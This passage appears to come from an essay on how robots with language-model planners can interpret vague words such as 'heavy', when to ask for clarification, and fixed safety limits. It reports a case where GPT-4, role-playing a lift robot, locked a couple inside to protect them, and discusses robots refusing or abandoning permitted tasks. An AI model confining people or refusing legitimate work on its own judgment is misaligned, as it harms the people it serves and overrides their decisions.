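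The objection still has some force, because someone has to choose the penalties. If a cautious manufacturer sets the penalty for a violation at 5,000 instead of 50, the humanoid will leave the 15 kg box whenever there is more than a 0.1% chance that the human standard applies. The formula then gives nearly the same result as always using the stricter standard.

### When refusing does harm

A robot can also harm people by doing nothing, which Asimov's First Law forbids. Sermanet and colleagues recall Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot must fetch fuel that people need but senses danger to itself at the source. It can't resolve the conflict, so it runs in circles.

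Suppose the 15 kg box has fallen against a door and trapped someone in a room that is filling with smoke, and the children are standing nearby. The robot may still be unsure what "heavy" means, but it should move the box, because the benefit is now perhaps 1,000 and the expected loss is only 15. The rule "when in doubt, use the stricter standard" would wrongly forbid this, so the objection succeeds against that version of the proposal. It fails against the expected-loss rule, provided that *B* includes the harm the robot would prevent.

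A planner could also overestimate that harm. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot that operated a lift and followed Asimov's laws. A passenger had told it about a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them, reasoning that confining them would do more harm than good. A planner that sets its own values for *B* and *C* could justify almost anything, so the people responsible for the robot should set the larger costs in advance.

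### Can one word have two standards?

In the combined sentence about the shelf and the children, the humanoid might treat the 15 kg box as not heavy when choosing a shelf but as heavy when choosing a route. People normally expect a repeated word to keep its meaning, and courts presume the same, though the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* notes that context can override this presumption.

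There are precedents for reading the same word by different standards. In Klein's furniture shop, a single use of "comfortable" was read by one standard for an armchair and another for a sofa. Doerfler (2019) argues in *Can a Statute Have More Than One Meaning?* that lawmakers, like other speakers, can use the same text to communicate different things to different audiences. Even the same provision could therefore mean different things in different cases.

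The expected-loss rule doesn't need this argument, because the robot's view of what the speaker means is the same in both calculations. It gave the human standard a probability of 30% each time. That was enough to rule out the route past the children, where a mistake could do serious harm, but not enough to decide the shelf case. Likewise, a person who thinks rain is unlikely may leave a coat at home but still cover a piano on an open lorry, without changing what they mean by "rain".

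The objection therefore fails against the expected-loss rule, but there is still a practical risk. If the humanoid stores "heavy means over 10 kg" after avoiding the children, it may wrongly apply that number to the shelves next week. *How to Construe a Hybrid Statute* (2007) describes a similar effect in American laws that have both civil and criminal uses. If a court has already given an ambiguous law a broad meaning in a civil case, a later criminal court may no longer regard the law as ambiguous, and the defendant loses the benefit of lenity. To avoid carrying a cut-off into the wrong task, the robot should also store its probabilities and the reason for its decision.

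### Can people predict what the robot will do?

Someone who sees the humanoid carry a 15 kg box on Monday and refuse on Tuesday may not realise that it refused because of the children, since they can't see the outcomes and probabilities it weighed. Struchiner and colleagues describe predictability as one of the main arguments for following the wording of a rule, because people who disagree about the rule's aims can still know what to expect.

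Language models may make the problem worse. In a study by He and colleagues, five open-weight models judged whether chatbot responses complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. The models generally preferred broad readings, but most leaned towards a narrow reading of a rule about being ethical and avoiding harm. The rule to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment" was among the five with the most disagreement, so telling planners to be cautious about prohibitions might produce different behaviour in different robots.

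Naming a method of interpretation generally reduced the disagreement, though some methods didn't help with every rule. A system instruction such as "in a prohibition, judge 'heavy' by the person at risk" might similarly make planners more consistent, but the models He and colleagues studied judged written conversations and didn't control robots.

A planner may also hide that it made a choice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this danger in courts that ask a language model for the ordinary meaning of a disputed word. The model's answer can look like a plain fact while leaving out the rival readings in dispute. Similarly, a robot that reports "the box is heavy" doesn't reveal whose standard it used. If it says "I'm treating anything over 10 kg as heavy near the children", the person who gave the instruction has a chance to correct it. In doubtful cases, the robot could ask before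 acting.

This is the strongest of the four objections to the expected-loss rule, because the rule's flexibility makes the robot hard to predict. Where several people work around a robot and need to know what it will do, a fixed limit such as "no loads over 10 kg past this line" may be better, even though the robot will sometimes take a longer route unnecessarily.

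## How can a robot settle which standard is meant?

A robot that can't tell whether "heavy" starts at 10 kg or 20 kg can ask the person. It can also act and wait for a correction, or announce the standard it is using so that the person can object. Limits on speed, force and distance that don't depend on the language model can keep some mistakes from hurting anyone.

### When is a question worth its cost?

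The expected-loss rule compares acting with doing nothing. The robot can also ask, which takes some of the person's attention and time. Suppose again that the humanoid has a 15 kg box to deliver past the children. The delivery is worth 5, breaking the speaker's rule is a loss of 50, and there is a 30% chance that the speaker meant the human standard of 10 kg. If asking is a loss of 1 and the answer is always right, the three options compare as follows.

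| Option | Speaker meant 10 kg (30%) | Speaker meant 20 kg (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the box | −45 | 5 | −10 |
| Leave the box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | −1 | 4 | 2.5 |

The robot should ask, because with these penalties asking is the best option whenever the probability that the human standard is meant is between about 2% and 80%. The shelf example used the same 30%, but the robot's best guess there had an expected penalty of only 0.6, so a question with a penalty of 1 wasn't worth asking.

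A robot that considers only its own uncertainty misses this difference. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks a question when the entropy of its beliefs, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the possible goals, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls, so the robot doesn't interrupt people repeatedly. But a 30/70 split has the same entropy whether a mistake would put a box on the wrong shelf or endanger a child, so at a given moment the robot would ask in both cases or in neither.

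People's answers can also be unhelpful or wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculates when a robot that has just failed at a task should ask a person before choosing a repair. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. The robot should then ask if its own diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. If a question costs 6, the cut-off falls to 24%, and at a cost of 10 the robot should never ask.

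A robot can sometimes use its sensors instead of asking a person. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, an object slipped from the gripper because the grip was too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too slippery. Software could identify the cause from force data 99% of the time, but no method that used camera images did better than 55%. So a robot that doesn't know a box's weight should usually measure it, and ask a person only which standard of "heavy" they mean.

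The six open vision-language models in the study were poor at deciding when to ask. Their rate of asking didn't follow a fourfold change in the penalty for asking. When Pathak and Krishna moved the answer "cannot be determined" from the end of a list to the beginning for six combinations of model and failure type, refusals to diagnose fell from 78–100% to 0–6% in three of them. They therefore recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties instead of the model's confidence.

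### KnowNo and later systems

KnowNo, an influential earlier method from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), lets the user choose a success rate. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each one a probability. A statistical technique called conformal prediction then sets a cut-off based on the chosen rate and on examples for which people have labelled the right step. If only one step is above the cut-off, the robot takes it. If several are, it asks the person to choose.

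Suppose the cut-off is 0.2, and the humanoid's model gives a probability of 0.55 to moving the 2 kg and 5 kg boxes, 0.35 to moving all three, and 0.10 to anything else. Two options are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one is meant. For a target of 85%, the method sets the cut-off low enough that the right step would be above it in at least 85% of similar situations.

KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than simpler methods, but still needed a lot. In kitchen trials with a real robot and an 85% target, the robot asked for help 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a simpler method. When it sorted toy food on a table with a 75% target, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that new situations resemble the labelled ones. The guarantee treats all failures alike, so a robot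 could meet its target even if every failure happened near the children.

Sun and colleagues object that KnowNo overlooks vagueness. This seems a little too strong, since one of its tests used instructions like "move a few blocks", for which the robot had to settle on a number. KnowNo can handle a vague threshold if the language model lists options based on different thresholds. But if every option assumes an adult's idea of "heavy", the person is never offered the robot-relative reading.

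Later systems estimate how useful an answer would be. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to predict what the user might want, how the user would answer a question, and how much the answer would improve the next action. In a household planning test with simulated users, their system satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the system also accounted for the possibility that users would correct a wrong answer, and asking first often brought no benefit when corrections took little effort.

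### Execute, ask or refuse

KnowNo chooses between acting and asking, but a robot may also need to refuse. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, describes a system from November 2026 that estimates how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It then picks the action with the lowest expected loss, using these penalties:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
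| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose "leave the heavy boxes" has a 70% chance of being clear and a 30% chance of being ambiguous. The expected loss is 1.5 for executing it, 0.7 for asking and 3.7 for refusing, so the robot asks. It would execute the instruction if the probability of "clear" were above 83%, or above about 95% if the alternative were "unsafe" instead of "ambiguous". An order to the small arm to pick up the 5 kg box belongs under "infeasible", which keeps the capability check separate from doubts about meaning.

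To get the probabilities, the language model classifies the instruction ten times and rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to 432 household instructions combines these answers. Derner tested the system with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. On 441 new household instructions, the average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the language model chose the action directly and 0.57 when it did so with the penalties listed in its prompt.

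This leads to more questions and fewer completed tasks for users. With CATWAY, the robot asked about 29% of the household instructions and executed 72% of the clear ones, compared with 23% and 92% with the simple prompt. The robot executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with CATWAY in any of the six set-ups. But with the simple prompt it executed an unsafe instruction only once in 852 decisions, so most of CATWAY's advantage must come from avoiding other kinds of error.

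In two new settings, a production cell and a delivery robot, a rule based on KnowNo did about as well as CATWAY, with an average loss of 0.053 compared with CATWAY's 0.052. The evidence therefore supports using some calibrated method more strongly than it supports choosing CATWAY over KnowNo. All the tests used written scenes and scripted replies, and no robot carried out the plans.

The household instructions that Derner counted as ambiguous were unclear about which object the person meant, not about whose strength sets the standard for "heavy". In the data used for fitting, the model gave the same classification all ten times for at least 74% of instructions. A model that tends to assume the human standard might likewise classify "leave the heavy boxes" as clear all ten times, and the robot would then probably act without asking.

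The wording of the question matters too. Derner's scripted robot asked, "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?", which leaves the speaker to work out what was unclear. For the humanoid, "Should I leave the 15 kg box?" is easier to answer, and the answer distinguishes a 10 kg standard from a 20 kg one. Asking about the 5 kg box wouldn't help, because it is below both standards. *MIGU* (2026) lets a robot ask a single yes-or-no question about features such as an object's colour, size or position, none of which would reveal whose strength the speaker has in mind.

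### Learning from "slower" and "not so close"

A robot told to go "slower" needs only its current speed and a direction of change, so the person doesn't have to define "slow" and the robot doesn't have to know whose body sets the standard. Wang, Wang and colleagues use this in BRIDGE, a system for robots that touch people (*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). A language model turns a remark into multipliers. By default, "go slower" halves the speed and "go faster" doubles it, while words such as "slightly" and "much" change the factor, which can be at most 3.

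Force works the same way. For "closer" and "further away", the multiplier sets how strongly the planned path bends towards or away from a part of the body, such as the elbow. A change can also apply mainly near one place. For a speed increase near the wrist, the factor at distance *d* from it is

1 + (*k* − 1) × exp(−*d*²/(2*σ*²)),

where *k* is the requested factor and *σ* is 7 cm. If someone wants the robot to move twice as fast near the wrist, its speed rises by 61% at a distance of 7 cm and by 14% at 14 cm.

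Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 tried BRIDGE while a robot scratched their arm, fed them apple sauce and wiped their forearm with a cloth. They could move the scratching to a marked spot, and they made the deliberately slow feeding three to four times faster. On average, the robot carried out a change 1.7 s after the person stopped speaking.

Corrections could help the guide robot described earlier, which moves at 1.5 m/s and leaves an elderly visitor behind. One "slower" reduces its speed to 0.75 m/s, just under the visitor's pace of 0.8 m/s, even though the robot has no data on the visitor's walking ability. The robot should store the new speed for this visitor only, because the next one may walk faster.

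But a correction comes after the robot has started, which can be too late to prevent harm. BRIDGE pauses the robot once the person has finished speaking. If "not so close" takes a second to say, an arm moving at 0.1 m/s travels 10 cm in that time, and a humanoid walking at 1.0 m/s travels a metre. If the robot has already released a 15 kg box into a frail person's hands, a correction can't undo the injury. Acting first is better suited to putting a box on a shelf, because someone can say "no, lower down" and the robot can move it.

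Silence isn't good evidence that the robot got it right. In one version of the study, the robot listened and paused but never changed its movement. When it wiped their arms, participants still tended to report achieving their goal, and their ratings didn't differ significantly from those for the full system. A robot that treated silence as approval could learn the wrong force.

### Distances that depend on the room

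Robots can also adjust how they interpret a vague word before anyone corrects them. Muthugala, Srimal and Jayasekara (2017), in *Enhancing Interpretation of Ambiguous Voice Instructions based on the Environment*, give the example of a person told to "move little forward". The person may move 1 to 1.5 m if a wall is 5 m away, but only 20 to 30 cm if the wall is 1 m away. Their robot, MIRob, uses the word, the free space in the room and the distance to the nearest obstacle in its path to calculate how far to move. In three reported cases, "medium" was about two thirds of the distance the robot was considering.

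A pointing gesture can change which distance the robot considers. In one trial, an obstacle stood 33 cm ahead, so the robot moved only 29 cm when told to "move far forward". When the user also pointed past the obstacle, the robot went around it and travelled 199 cm. Five graduate students rated the robot's understanding at 8.0 out of 10 with gestures and 6.4 without, and they needed fewer commands with gestures in eight of ten room layouts. These results are encouraging, but the group was small and included none of the older people such robots are meant to help.

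The standard here comes from the room rather than from anyone's body. Muthugala and Jayasekara (2017), in *Enhancing User Satisfaction by Adapting Robot's Perception of Uncertain Information*, adjust the meanings of "far" and "little" to user feedback as well as to the surroundings, and report that this improved user satisfaction. Muthugala (2018), in *Enhancing interpretation of uncertain information in Navigational commands for service robots*, extends the approach to "near". Users have to put up with some wrong guesses while the robot learns. A rule that has the robot cross most of a gap may work when the gap ends at a wall, but it needs a separate safety distance when the gap ends at a person.

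### Saying whose limit it is

A robot can make its standard clear in a few words. It can say "That is over my 3 kg limit" to report a failed capability check, or "that may be heavy for you" to refer to the listener's strength. "That's too heavy" could mean either. Naming the limit also tells the listener something they can't learn from the arm's appearance and movements.

The BRIDGE study supports spoken feedback in general, though it didn't test statements that name a body. The robot either confirmed a change or asked a question, and it asked in response to 17% of remarks. Participants found it more interactive than a version that made the same changes silently. They were also more confident that it had understood them and could tell more easily what had changed. All 18 preferred the version that spoke and valued its questions, but they agreed less about its confirmations, which one participant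 thought could become "annoying" over time. So a robot should probably state its standard when two readings would lead to different actions, and otherwise act without stating it.

Designers can remove some of the doubt in advance by replacing the adjective with a number and stating whose body it applies to. For the frail father described earlier, who can hold 8 kg, they could replace "heavy" with a weight limit well below 8 kg.

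| | Rule for the humanoid |
|---|---|
| Before | Don't hand heavy objects to people. |
| After | Don't release an object over 4 kg into the hands of the owner's father. Lift the object first to measure its weight. If it weighs more than 4 kg, put it on the table and tell him why. |

The new rule leaves out the robot's 20 kg payload and gives the robot something useful to do instead of refusing. But someone has to find out how much the father can hold, update the figure if his health changes and write another rule for visitors. The weight limit also doesn't cover every danger, since a 2 kg pan of boiling water is within it. And planners often fail to follow rules in a prompt, even clear ones.

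### Fixed limits beneath the language model

Some limits should therefore hold however the planner interprets a command. BRIDGE caps the speed of the robot's hand at 0.1 m/s. If the arm is moving at 0.08 m/s and someone says "faster", the language model may double the speed to 0.16 m/s, but the arm will move at only 0.1 m/s. The cap holds even if the model mistakes "slower" for "faster". Limits on contact force and distance from people can work the same way.

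The table applies such limits to mistakes from earlier examples, assuming that the robot's measurements are correct.

| What the planner does | Fixed limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the small arm to lift the 5 kg pot as a "light" one | 3 kg payload | The pot stays where it is |
| Lets the humanoid walk until someone is 1.2 m away | 2.66 m separation | The humanoid stops in time |
| Presses a cloth too hard against someone's arm | Maximum contact force | The robot presses less hard |
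| Hands the 15 kg box to the frail father | 20 kg payload | The limit doesn't prevent the handover |
| Leaves the 15 kg box that the owner wanted moved | None applies | The job isn't done |

Fixed limits catch actions that exceed a number, but they don't show whether a permitted action is the one the speaker wanted. The father's case needs a limit based on his body, which the robot can apply only if it has identified who is receiving the box. Leaving the owner's box behind is safe but useless, and it breaks no limit on speed, force or distance.

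Derner's tests suggest that a numeric check does little to improve understanding. In one version, the language model wrote a plan, and a program rejected it if it broke a numeric safety limit or used a skill or location the robot didn't have. In the production cell and delivery settings, whose rules included payload and speed, the average loss was 0.364 with or without the program. On household instructions it was slightly higher with the program, 0.828 against 0.816. The program checked only written plans, though. A limit in the robot's controller also applies to movements that no plan describes, such as an arm drifting towards someone's face.

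A fixed limit also has a drawback for users. At 0.1 m/s, a spoon takes at least 5 s to travel half a metre, however often the person says "faster". If the robot stays at its cap without explanation, the person may think it hasn't heard. The controller should therefore tell the planner which limit it applied, so that the robot can say "this is as fast as I'm allowed to go near you". Likewise, if the payload check stops the arm from lifting the 5 kg pot and returns only "failed", the planner may try again. If the check returns the measured weight and the limit, the robot can ask someone else to carry the pot.
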